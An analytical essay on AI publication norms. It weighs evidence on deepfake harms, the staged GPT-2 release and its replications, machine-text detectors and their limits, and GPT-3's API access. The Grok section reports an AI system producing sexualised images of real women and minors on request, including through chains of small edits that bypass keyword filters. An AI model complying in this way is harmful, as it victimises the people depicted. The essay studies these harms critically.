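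Whether more cautious publishing could have prevented any of these harms depends on which tools people used. A norm against releasing weights affects people who would have downloaded them, but it doesn't stop a company from offering the same ability as a service.

### Elections

In October 2019, Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that made deepfake detection software, published a survey of how people were using deepfakes. Rappler (2019) quotes its chief executive, Giorgio Patrini, as saying they were "already destabilizing political processes". Hwang was more measured in 2020. He expected crude deepfakes to become easier to make, but thought detectors could mostly contain them. He considered custom-made fakes from skilled groups the greater long-term threat. The alarm peaked in January 2024, at the start of a year of major elections, when the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation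 the world's most severe short-term risk.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan classified all 78 cases of AI use that the magazine WIRED had collected from that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that content similar to each of the 39 deceptive cases would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI.

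People also made plenty of deceptive content without AI. They slowed down a recording of Kamala Harris to make her sound drunk or ill, and cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian politician Rahul Gandhi. The News Literacy Project, which tracked misinformation about the 2024 US election, found such "cheap fakes" seven times as often as AI-generated fakes.

Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted before 2024 that AI would not cause a wave of misinformation, so they had a stake in the result. Their cost estimates are convincing for a single video or image. They are less relevant to the fear behind the staged release of GPT-2, which was that somebody would produce text in bulk. At a few hundred dollars each, 10,000 fakes would cost millions.

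The even split between honest and deceptive uses could also be misleading, because the WIRED list contains only cases that somebody noticed. If it included 80 percent of the honest uses but only 20 percent of the deceptive ones, the 39 honest cases would represent about 49 actual uses and the 39 deceptive cases 195, so four-fifths of all uses would be deceptive. The list could equally overstate the deceptive share, since journalists are more likely to report a forged phone call than a harmless meme.

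A second collection gives an even lower share of deceptive fakes. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, sorted 70 deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election by whether they looked realistic and whether they flattered their subject:

| | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 11.6% | 10.1% |
| Unrealistic | 34.8% | 43.5% |

About eight of the 70 were the kind of fake people had feared, a realistic video that makes a politician look bad. Many of the others were closer to cartoons, such as images that used a famous dead squirrel to rally support for Donald Trump. People who used newer AI tools were no more likely to make the realistic, damaging kind than people who used traditional editing software.

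*Generative Propaganda*, by Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, draws on interviews with 72 people around the 2024 elections in India and Taiwan. In Taiwan the researchers interviewed people who fight propaganda, such as fact-checkers and officials. In India they also interviewed people who make political content, including consultants and influencers. The fact-checkers had expected deceptive deepfakes but saw relatively few. The Indian creators' motives help explain why, since they mostly wanted to persuade people and often made the use of AI obvious to avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputations.

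The interviews by Daepp and colleagues are better evidence about Indian creators who were willing to talk than about anyone running a secret campaign. Fear of a lawsuit or a bad reputation, which may restrain a local consultant, hardly restrains a foreign government. The study as a whole is also less reassuring than its finding on deepfakes. Interviewees described campaigns that used AI to translate messages into other languages and to reword the same message many times, which makes copied posts harder to detect. Zelikman had a similar worry about fake public comments in 2019.

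American campaigns used far more AI in 2026. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) had identified at least 164 political ads that used AI, up from 33 in May, with just under $80 million behind them. About 69 percent of the ads did not disclose the AI. After the midterms, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported a count by the journalism institute Poynter that put the spending at more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 elections. That implies a 2024 total of only about $60,000, so the growth rate mainly reflects the low starting point and does not measure the effect on voters. The Wesleyan count also includes any ad that AI generated or enhanced, so many of the ads it counted were not deepfakes.

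NPR reported in a headline that "AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere" (Javaid, 2026). James Talarico, one of the candidates most targeted by deepfakes, won his Senate race in Texas. But a candidate can lose votes to a deepfake and still win. To measure the ads' effect, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and did not see them.

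According to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*, a small-scale experiment at Utah Valley University found that deepfakes changed opinions about as much as real media did, and that viewers found them at least as credible. However, even a deepfake that persuades as well as a real ad is only one of the many ads voters see.

In 2019 OpenAI listed misleading news articles and online impersonation among the possible misuses of GPT-2. The closest match to that warning came in October 2026, when OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write articles in their names. The operatives tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published them (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

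OpenAI could catch the operatives because they were using its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company would have had a record of it. Reports from AI companies therefore miss the operations that open weights would help most, along with any that the companies fail to notice on their own services. OpenAI's search for misuse of GPT-2 had the same limitation.

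Hosted services are prominent among the tools known to have been used for political fakes. In the best-known American case, a phone call in January 2024 used a fake Joe Biden voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. PolitiFact reported that the magician who made the audio needed 20 minutes and $1. He had reportedly used ElevenLabs, a commercial voice-cloning service. The consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated the stunt during that election.

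### Fraud

A real case supported the 2019 warnings about fraud. Earlier that year, a caller who sounded like the head of a German company persuaded the chief executive of its British subsidiary to transfer about €220,000. Fortune (2019) reported that the victim's insurer, Euler Hermes, had publicised the case to raise awareness, and that security experts expected more such frauds. The insurer's investigator thought the thieves had used commercial voice software.

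A much larger theft became public in February 2024. An employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with deepfakes of the company's finance chief and other colleagues, and sent the thieves about $25 million. IEEE Spectrum had warned of something similar, fake videos of chief executives that would deceive the public, but these thieves deceived one employee on a private call.

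Total losses are much harder to establish. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024, but it sorted them by type of scam, such as investment fraud, and did not separate scams that used AI. A criminal who clones a boss's voice is therefore in the same category as one who impersonates the boss only by email. Many victims also never learn whether the voice on the phone was synthetic, and companies have good reasons not to disclose that they were fooled.

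The more dramatic figures come mostly from businesses that sell protection. *Combatting deepfakes*, a 2024 policy paper that argues for a ban on deepfakes, cites a 3,000 percent increase in deepfake fraud between 2022 and 2023. Its source is Onfido, which sells identity checks. An increase of that size could mean a rise from 10 cases to 310 or from 10,000 to 310,000. Fraud with synthetic media is real and sometimes very expensive, but these figures are not good enough to show what share of all fraud it accounts for.

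The quality of the fake may also matter more in fraud than in politics. Kapoor and Narayanan left four scam videos of politicians out of their argument for this reason. A supporter may share a crude fake because it fits what they already believe, but for the scam to work, a finance employee has to believe that the person on the call is the boss.

### Sexual abuse

Deeptrace's *The State of Deepfakes* (2019) counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost twice as many as seven months earlier, and found that 96 percent were pornographic. Every pornographic video in the sample showed a woman, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*. Four websites devoted to deepfake pornography had received more than 134 million views between them.

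These figures cover only videos that Deeptrace found in English-language sources. The company could not count what people shared in private, and deepfakes that pornography sites advertise are easier to find than those a propagandist hides. The 96 percent is therefore probably a poor estimate of pornography's share of all deepfakes, but the count showed that sexual abuse was the main visible use.

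A later survey, published in 2024 by Rebecca Umbach and colleagues, questioned more than 16,000 people in ten countries. Of these, 2.2 percent said that somebody had made or shared synthetic intimate images of them, or threatened to, and 1.8 percent admitted doing this to somebody else. Surveys can count victims whose images never appeared on a public website, but not those who do not know that the images exist.

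As the tools have become easier to use, classmates and colleagues have become common targets. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) point out that a person with no technical skill can now make a sexual image of someone from a single photograph. MrDeepFakes, for years the best-known forum for sexual deepfake videos, allowed only celebrities as targets, but the message board 4chan has no such rule.

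The largest episode so far began in December 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI let users of its chatbot Grok edit images on the social network X. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes the four steps previously needed to make and share a sexual deepfake: finding a tool, uploading photographs of the target, generating the image in private and posting it. On X, a user could reply to a woman's photograph with a request, and Grok would post the result publicly in the same conversation.

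AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53 percent of more than 20,000 images. The New York Times (2026) used two AI models to sort 525,000 images and estimated that Grok had posted about 1.8 million sexualised images of women. It also reported an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, of more than three million sexualised images of people, not only women.

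| Who measured | When Grok made the images | Sample | What they counted | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | 20,000 images | Any sexualised image | About 65% |
| Fontana and colleagues | February 19 to March 27 | 50,041 conversations | Sexual images of real people that a user had asked for | About 3% |

The CCDH's estimate of about 3 million sexualised images, 65 percent of the total, implies that Grok produced around 4.6 million images in those 11 days. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, or about 0.5 percent. Applied to the total, that rate gives about 23,000, which matches the group's published figure. With only 101 cases, chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29 percent of the sampled images of children were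 still accessible on X in mid-January.

Much of the apparent fall from 65 percent to 3 percent probably comes from counting different things. The CCDH classified images by what they showed, so a picture of an invented woman in a bikini could count, as could one that a user had requested of herself. Fontana and colleagues counted a conversation only if a user asked Grok to sexualise a real person and Grok complied. Their AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, but the estimate fell to about 1,500 after human annotators checked its work.

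Missing images cannot explain the gap. Fontana and colleagues could not retrieve the pictures from 1,436 conversations, perhaps because X or the users had deleted them. Even if all of them had been abusive, the share would have been only about 6 percent. X had also limited image generation to paying users by then, which may have reduced the abuse, but nobody measured it using the same definition before and after the change.

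Even by the lower figure, there was a lot of abuse. About 81 percent of the targets appeared to be women, and almost a quarter were private individuals. Users asked Grok to make the clothing more revealing in 60 percent of the abusive conversations, and to remove clothing or add nudity in 42 percent. They could combine these requests, and often reached a sexual image through a series of small edits. A filter that only checks for the word "nude" would miss such edits.

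All these counts cover only what was public on X. Indicator, a publication about online deception, cites the Internet Watch Foundation as saying that people had also used Grok's separate app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, adds that such images on X extended well beyond those made with Grok and that the company had blocked research into them.

### The Take It Down Act

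President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, before the Grok episode. The law made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including synthetic ones, and gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

The early evidence on deterrence is discouraging. Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three other websites after the House of Representatives passed the bill and MrDeepFakes shut down soon afterwards. They counted new posts, new contributors and new requests for images each week, and used a weighted mix of comparable data to estimate what those counts would have been without the two events. They compared the estimates with the actual counts and found no sign that the events had reduced activity.

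The study cannot separate the effects of the vote and the shutdown because they came so close together. Users who lost MrDeepFakes may have moved to the other three sites, which would hide any deterrent effect of the law. The study and all the Grok counts above also cover a period before platforms had to remove images on request. That duty could matter more than the criminal penalties. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier test in which researchers reported intimate images to X. Reports of non-consensual nudity led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints got similar images removed quickly.

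### Doubt about real recordings

Chesney and Citron predicted in 2018 that liars would benefit as the public learned about deepfakes. The two cases Patrini cited in 2019 fit this prediction better than they fit his own. In Gabon, the president's opponents suggested that a strange-looking New Year's address was a deepfake, and soldiers attempted a coup about a week later. In Malaysia, a politician's allies dismissed a sex video as a fake. Nobody has shown that either video was synthetic, so public awareness of deepfakes may have had more effect in both cases than any actual deepfake.

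The best evidence comes from five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, which Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno published in the *American Political Science Review*. Participants learned about a real scandal involving a politician. Some then saw an invented response in which the politician falsely called the story fake, while others saw an apology or no response. Among voters of both parties, calling the story fake won the politician more support than apologising or staying silent.

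In the experiments, politicians' denials of a scandal worked only when people had read about it, and were largely ineffective when people had seen video of it. This suggests that the liar's dividend was real but had little to do with deepfakes, since politicians could dismiss a written report as fake news long before anyone could fake a video. But the experiments took place before realistic video generators were widely available, and viewers may trust video less now.

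Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily was more concerned about people dismissing real material than about them believing fakes. Chatbots offer little help to voters who want to check. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

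There is no good count of how often people have escaped blame by calling a genuine recording fake. To count a case, a researcher would need to know that the recording was genuine and that enough people believed the denial to make a difference. The count would miss the most successful lies, because everyone would still think those recordings were fake.

### Could publication norms have prevented it?

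Of the feared harms, stricter publication norms would probably have done least to prevent doubt about real videos. A politician can dismiss a real video as fake without having deepfake software, as long as the audience has heard that such software exists. Withholding code would not have reduced that awareness, and a well-publicised refusal to release a model might even have increased the doubt.

Commercial services were the likely source in several of the best-known political and fraud cases. The Biden call and the Iranian articles both came from systems whose weights were not public. OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT and its monitoring of accounts mattered in the Iranian case, but a rule about publishing weights would have made no difference. Any control on AI is also limited because propagandists can always make fakes with ordinary editing software.

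Grok is an even clearer example. xAI kept the weights and ran the image editor as a service, as advocates of structured access recommend. It could therefore have refused requests, but having that control did not make xAI use it to prevent the abuse. The Partnership on AI had noticed in 2021 that its advice covered publishing research much better than launching products, and the Grok images came from a launched product.

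Publication norms had the best chance of limiting the sexual images that people make on their own computers. In 2022 Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and users soon adapted it to make pornography, often with LoRAs, small add-on files that teach a model to draw a particular person or style. Researchers at Oxford reported in 2025 finding nearly 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of identifiable people. People can also download DeepFaceLab, a face-swapping program that appeals to makers of deepfakes because nobody oversees its use, according to *Combatting deepfakes*.

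Even here, open models were only part of the supply. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) analysed 282,154 posts on 4chan and found that users mainly asked each other for models and LoRAs. Grok accounted for 12.9 percent of mentions of named models and Stable Diffusion for 11.7 percent. These figures measure mentions rather than images, so they do not show which model caused more abuse, but they suggest that a user who could not get an open model could often have used a hosted one instead.

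It is harder to tell whether the commercial "nudify" apps that succeeded DeepNude rely on openly released models. Their customers see a website, but the company behind it may be running an open-weight model it downloaded for free. Studies of these apps have mostly described their features, prices and marketing. Nobody can say how much of this abuse relied on published weights until researchers trace more of the images to the models that made them.

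## Did delaying a release buy useful time?

Withholding a tool denies it to people who would misuse it, but also to people who would build defences against it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, explains what determines which group loses more. Scholars of war use "offence-defence balance" to mean how easy it is to attack compared with defending, and the paper applies the idea to scientific knowledge.

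They considered only deliberate misuse and the defences against it, and left out the ordinary benefits of publishing, such as better science and economic growth. A paper could therefore help criminals more than their victims and still be worth publishing.

### What attackers and defenders gain from a publication

Publishing research helps attackers only if they would not have had the knowledge anyway. They might make the discovery themselves or get it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore the argument that a competitor is about to publish the same thing, because if every laboratory used it, none would ever hold anything back. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

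That is a good way to choose a norm, but it cannot show how much a particular delay achieved, because that depends on what competitors actually did. The later marginal-risk test does take into account models that competitors have already published.

Attackers also have to be able to use what they get. This depends on whether they read and understand research, how much of what they need is in the publication, and whether they can adapt defensive knowledge for their own purposes. For example, a forger can study a detector's design to learn what to avoid.

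The people who gain most from a release are therefore skilled enough to apply the research but not to do it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and it depends on what a laboratory releases. A new idea is most useful to strong engineers who had not quite thought of it. Code helps weaker programmers more, since strong ones could rewrite it from the paper. Weights help people who cannot afford to train the model.

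Defenders gain little from a warning if they already knew about the danger. If they do learn something, its value depends on:

- how many people start working on a solution
- whether a good solution exists, such as a small repair or a reliable way to detect the attack
- how easily the solution spreads, since one engineer can fix a website for all its users but nobody can change everyone's locks at once

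### Why nobody can patch a voice

All these points favor publishing software flaws. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Hackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so secrecy gives little protection. Publishing a flaw after warning the software's maker therefore usually helps defenders more than attackers.

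Flaws in door locks are much slower and more expensive to fix than flaws in software. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete solution was to replace every lock and give up the convenience of a master key. The researcher had followed the customs of computer security, but locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible.

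Shevlane and Dafoe think misuse of AI is often more like the locks. Their example is the 2019 fraud in which a caller used a cloned voice to impersonate a chief executive. The fraud relied on people recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. A company can require a second check before a large payment, but families will go on trusting voices on the telephone. A telephone company could try to detect synthetic speech, but it would have to monitor private calls and pay for a lot of computing, and it would sometimes flag real people. People rely on faces in much the same way.

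They also found that both sides of the GPT-2 debate borrowed from computer security. OpenAI called its decision "responsible disclosure". Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students who copied GPT-2, criticised the delay in an interview with them, pointing out that software researchers often wait only about a month. Salesforce's chief scientist, Richard Socher, first said that such models were not dangerous, and later that they were dangerous enough for researchers to need open access. A month is long enough for software because a programmer can finish a patch in that time, but nobody could have finished a defence against synthetic text that quickly.

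Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research with a risk of misuse would make people less safe in "a significant fraction of cases". They reasoned from examples and did not measure how often this happens.

### GPT-2 and a face-swapping program

Their questions give different answers for GPT-2 and for a program like FakeApp, which let hobbyists make face-swapped videos at home.

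| Question | Full GPT-2, February 2019 | A packaged face-swapping program |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have had it anyway? | Some governments could build it, but most spammers could not | Most could not build it, but users share it freely |
| Can attackers use it? | Yes, with some programming | Yes, with a suitable home computer |
| Would defenders have had it anyway? | Large platforms could build it, but many universities could not | People who build detectors could, but it is no use to the women in the videos |
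| Does a good defence exist? | Only in part, through detectors and checks on accounts | Only in part for political fakes, and hardly at all for sexual ones |
| Can the defence spread? | A few large platforms could protect many readers, though not those on small sites | Large platforms can remove videos, but sites devoted to them will not |

Whether delaying GPT-2's release bought useful time depends on which attackers matter most. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against thinking only of the most capable ones, such as governments, because many others have less talent and computing power. The weights would have been most useful to people who could program but could not pay for the training. Large platforms would have learned less from the release, since companies such as Facebook already employ many AI researchers. On security alone, their framework slightly favours withholding the full GPT-2 while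 it remains expensive to copy.

The case for withholding the face-swapping program is much stronger. The program contains everything an abuser needs, and there is hardly any defence against sexual fakes. But hobbyists made the program, so no laboratory could have delayed it. Researchers could only have made the work harder, by publishing less of the code and fewer of the tools that the hobbyists built on.

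### How long was GPT-2 exclusive?

Other groups caught up with OpenAI quickly in 2019:

| Group | Date | Parameters | Cost | What the group released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI (Grover) | May | 1.5 billion | About $35,000 | Code and smaller models, with the largest model for approved researchers at first |
| Connor Leahy | June | 1.5 billion | €600–800, plus free computing from Google | Code and smaller models only |
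| NVIDIA | August | 8.3 billion | 512 GPUs for about nine days | Code and a smaller model |
| Vanya Cohen and Aaron Gokaslan | August | 1.5 billion | About $50,000 worth of computing, which Google donated | The full model |

Grover had the same architecture and size as GPT-2 but was trained only on news articles. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues spent $10,000 collecting the articles and $25,000 training the model for two weeks (*Defending Against Neural Fake News*, 2019).

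Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich. He wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had spent about 200 hours on the project and had never used this type of model. He planned to publish his copy on July 1 unless someone convinced him not to.

The copy turned out to be poor. OpenAI helped him measure its perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next word. If a model gives the n words of a text the probabilities p1 to pn, its perplexity is

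exp(−(ln p1 + ... + ln pn) / n).

According to Leahy's *Addendum*, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.63 on a test called LAMBADA, and his copy had a perplexity of 109.47. A perplexity of 10 means a model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Leahy thought his copy was probably less dangerous than even the smallest GPT-2, though he believed its faults were easy to fix.

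Leahy decided not to release his copy. He was still unconvinced after talking with OpenAI staff for an hour, but he changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI. Leahy came to think that researchers should be able to delay a release for safety reasons without losing out to someone who rushes ahead. He called his decision mostly symbolic. It supported the norm OpenAI wanted but did not extend OpenAI's lead, because the copy was too weak to matter much.

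Cohen and Gokaslan had no experience with language models either, but their copy scored about as well as GPT-2 on most tests. They adapted Grover's published code and kept most of its settings. The Grover team had withheld its largest model, but the code it released in June gave the two students what they needed to build a similar one. Leahy had at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but he did most of his work in April and May, before that release. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that getting good code and settings was a bigger obstacle than getting hardware.

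NVIDIA's *MegatronLM* describes a model 5.6 times as large as GPT-2, and *Megatron-LM* (2019) puts its training time at 9.2 days, which is about 113,000 GPU-hours on 512 GPUs. Renting that much computing would have cost about $104,000 at the price in Jeremy Howard's estimate, $7.34 an hour for eight GPUs, although NVIDIA used its own machines. NVIDIA ended OpenAI's technical lead but did not release the large model's weights, so it gave the public nothing comparable to download.

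By August, OpenAI knew of more than five replications, but it did not name or date them. It wrote that talking with other groups was difficult because the systems involved were confidential and it was often unclear whom to contact. The true number could have been higher, since a group that wanted to misuse its copy was unlikely to tell OpenAI.

The delay therefore lasted for different lengths of time, depending on who wanted the model:

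- A well-equipped laboratory could have a similar model after about three months, judging by Grover.
- Anybody who needed to download a full-size model had to wait about six months, from February 14 until Cohen and Gokaslan published theirs in late August.
- OpenAI itself waited almost nine months, until November 5.

OpenAI gained very little by waiting the last ten weeks. Six months is a generous estimate of the useful time it gained overall, because it released the 355-million-parameter model in May and the 774-million-parameter one in August. Others might have taken longer to copy GPT-2 if OpenAI had published less about it. Jack Clark also suspects that OpenAI's refusal to release the model made replication a challenge, which may have sped up copying.

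Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release was not "particularly useful in this case" because GPT-2 was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent. Six months could still have been valuable if defenders had used them well.

### What researchers did with the time

Some defenders started work almost immediately. On March 8, three weeks after the announcement, Boing Boing's *A machine-learning system that guesses whether text was produced by machine-learning systems* (2019) linked to GLTR, a free tool from researchers at Harvard and IBM.

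GLTR colours each word of a text according to how predictable it is. At every position, a language model ranks all the words that might come next. GLTR marks the actual word green if it ranks in the top 10, yellow if it is in the top 100, red if it is in the top 1,000, and purple otherwise. Programs that write text usually choose likely words, so their text is mostly green and yellow. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) found that human-written texts used words outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as generated ones.

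They tested the tool on 35 students in a university class on language processing. Each student judged five texts without the colours, had a short tutorial, and then judged five more with them. Accuracy rose from 54 to 72 percent. Three of every five texts were fake, so the initial 54 percent was lower than the 60 percent a student would have scored by always answering "fake". Some of the improvement may have come from the tutorial and from practice, since every student used the colours second.

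GLTR ranked words with the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had released on the first day. Gehrmann and colleagues used samples that OpenAI had published from the withheld full model, so they could build a defence against that model without having it.

Zellers and colleagues, who built Grover, thought defenders needed more than that. Grover writes an article from a headline, a date, an author and the web address of a news site. The researchers had it rewrite articles from propaganda websites, then paid people to rate both versions. The average trustworthiness score rose from 2.19 for the originals to 2.42 for the rewrites, out of 3. Raters judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, so the result mostly shows that Grover imitated the style of good journalism better than the propagandists did, not that more people believed the claims. Grover's imitations of real news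 scored lower than real articles.

Grover was also the best detector of its own articles, with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 73 percent for the best other detector. Part of that gap comes from size, because the largest Grover was far bigger than the others. Among detectors with about 350 million parameters, Grover scored 79.5 percent on articles written by the largest Grover, compared with 70.1 for GPT-2 and 68.0 for Google's BERT.

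Zellers and colleagues suggest that a generator is good at detecting its own text because it can compute which words it would have excluded. Grover chose each word from only the most likely candidates, whose probabilities added up to, for example, 96 percent. Suppose a person picks a word from the remaining 4 percent one time in 25. The chance that the person writes n words without picking one of these is 0.96^n, which is about 1.7 percent for 100 words and about one in 700 million for 500 words. A long article with no such words is therefore almost certainly synthetic. But a detector needs the cut-off for each word, and a different model would put the cut-offs in slightly different places.

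In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, lead author Rowan Zellers used this result to defend releasing the model. He argued that Grover was too hard to control to do much damage, that a serious propagandist could afford to train something larger, and that researchers needed the weights to study such attacks. His team still released Grover in stages. It published the code and smaller models in June, gave the largest model to more than 30 research teams that applied, and released it to everyone several months later. Zellers found checking applicants slow, and admitted that his team had made up its own rules. He wanted the field to agree on common ones, perhaps with reviewers voting on whether to release a model's weights.

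Solaiman and colleagues at OpenAI reached a different conclusion. They found that a detector built on RoBERTa, which does not generate text, beat one built on a GPT-2 model of similar size. They agreed that releasing generators helps defenders, but noted that it also helps people misuse them.

Defenders could build much more accurate detectors when they had samples from the withheld model. OpenAI's detector was 79 percent accurate on the full GPT-2's text when trained on text from the smallest version, and 96 percent accurate when trained on the full model's own text. (Both figures are for nucleus sampling.) The results for Grover were similar. A detector trained on between 16 and 256 articles from the largest Grover, plus thousands from a smaller one, was about 78 percent accurate. With 5,000 articles from the largest, accuracy rose to about 92 percent.

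This supports OpenAI's decision in May to publish samples from the models it was still withholding. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend that researchers publish the material most useful for defence first.

Still, most of this work produced prototypes. Large platforms did not disclose the details of their defences, so outsiders could not tell whether any had installed a text detector by November. Defenders could have done the research faster with the full model, so the delay helped them only by giving them a head start on people who had no copy.

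### Detection since 2019

The detectors of 2019 did not provide a lasting defence because each worked best on the kind of text it was trained on. OpenAI's simpler detector was 76 percent accurate on text from a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. The Grover team also generated many articles and discarded those its detector caught. The remaining articles were harder to detect until the team retrained the detector on them.

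There is also a limit that no amount of engineering can remove. Let P(x) be the probability that a person writes the text x, and Q(x) the probability that a model does. If half of the texts are human and half synthetic, the highest accuracy any detector can reach is

1/2 + 1/4 × (the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all possible texts).

If people and the model never write the same text, the sum is 2 and a perfect detector is possible. As the model gets better at imitating people, the sum shrinks towards zero and the best possible accuracy falls towards 50 percent. Solaiman and colleagues expected detectors that look only at the text to fail for this reason.

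More recent evidence is mixed, and it concerns pictures and sound more than writing. The detectors that WITNESS praised in 2025 were given clear video. The chatbots that did badly in the Brennan Center's 2026 tests were not specialised detectors, so their results are weak evidence of what the best software can do. For text, accuracy figures from 2019 do not show how well a detector would work on the much better models of 2026.

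### When a delay works better

A delay protects people best if defenders can finish their work before attackers get the tool. Suppose defenders need d months, the laboratory waits w months, and a rival publishes something similar after r months. Attackers get the tool after w or r months, whichever is shorter. If defenders start on the first day, the number of months in which attackers have the tool and defenders are not ready is

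d − min(w, r), or zero if that is negative.

Suppose a laboratory has a new voice-cloning model, and banks need four months to stop identifying customers by voice. If the laboratory waits four months and no rival publishes, the banks are never exposed. If it waits six, the last two months only hold up legitimate uses. If a rival publishes after one month, the banks are exposed for three months, however long the laboratory waits. For GPT-2, the wait was almost nine months and a rival published after about six, but nobody could say how long readers and websites needed to prepare.

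A delay is therefore more useful when a model is expensive to train and few others know how to build it, since both make r larger. GPT-2 was a poor candidate for a delay because students could copy it with donated computing. High training costs also slow copying only for a while, because they fall over time. Willison (2024) links to a demonstration that trained the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20. The version OpenAI withheld has about 12 times as many parameters, but its training costs have fallen too.

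The laboratory also has to tell defenders what is coming and give them something they can use to prepare. This approach works well for a model that finds software flaws, because programmers can fix the flaws before its release.

No one could finish a defence against sexual deepfakes in a few months. A delay still has some value because it spares the people whom abusers would have targeted in that time. But once the ability to make such images is public, it can rarely be withdrawn, as Ovadya and Whittlestone warned. A laboratory whose image model can undress people in photographs should spend the delay trying to remove that ability, and should not release the weights merely because the delay is over.

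## Do frontier release practices descend from these precedents?

In August 2019, OpenAI predicted that staged release, combined with sharing models with selected partners, would be "a key foundation of responsible publication in AI". Developers now restrict access to many frontier models, the most capable general models of their time, and often let a small group use a model before anyone else. These practices look like what OpenAI predicted, but a company might adopt them to make money or to keep its methods from a rival.

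### Three tests of descent

A developer that cites a precedent when explaining a later decision may have been influenced by it. The citation proves that the developer knew about the precedent, but the developer may have decided for other reasons and added the reference afterwards. Shared staff are also evidence of influence, since people who worked on both releases would have brought their experience with them. The weakest evidence is a recurring mechanism, such as giving a model to a few users and then to more, because software companies ran limited trials of new products long before GPT-2.

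Four other causes could produce similar behaviour. A company that sells access to a model loses revenue if customers can run their own copies. It may also want to hide its methods from competitors. A large model is expensive to run, which limits how many people a company can serve. A company may block fake images of celebrities because celebrities can sue.

The best evidence is therefore behaviour that would be unlikely if these were the only causes. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a company would sell access to a model and keep the weights, whether or not it had ever heard of GPT-2. Its decision to sell access is then no evidence either way about GPT-2's influence. Turning away paying customers because they might misuse the model is better evidence, because a company interested only in revenue would rarely do so.

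A precedent can also do damage. It can lead a company to guard against the wrong danger, or make ordinary commercial secrecy look responsible.

### GPT-3 and the rented model

In June 2020, OpenAI began offering its new language model, GPT-3, through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sent text to OpenAI's computers and received a continuation, while OpenAI kept the model's weights.

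OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. Selling access would help pay for its research. The models were so expensive to run that hardly anyone except larger companies could have used the weights. Selling access would also let OpenAI respond to misuse by changing or withdrawing a customer's access.

GPT-3 passes all three tests. In its announcement, OpenAI discussed GPT-2 and explained that one of its main concerns in 2019 had been malicious use, "which is difficult to prevent once a model is open sourced". The Middlebury Institute, one of the four research partners for GPT-2, took part in the first private trial of GPT-3. OpenAI also planned to give a small group access first and broaden access over time.

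But two of OpenAI's three reasons were revenue and computing cost, and either alone could have led it to withhold the weights. In September, OpenAI (2020) licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out that the company had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology.

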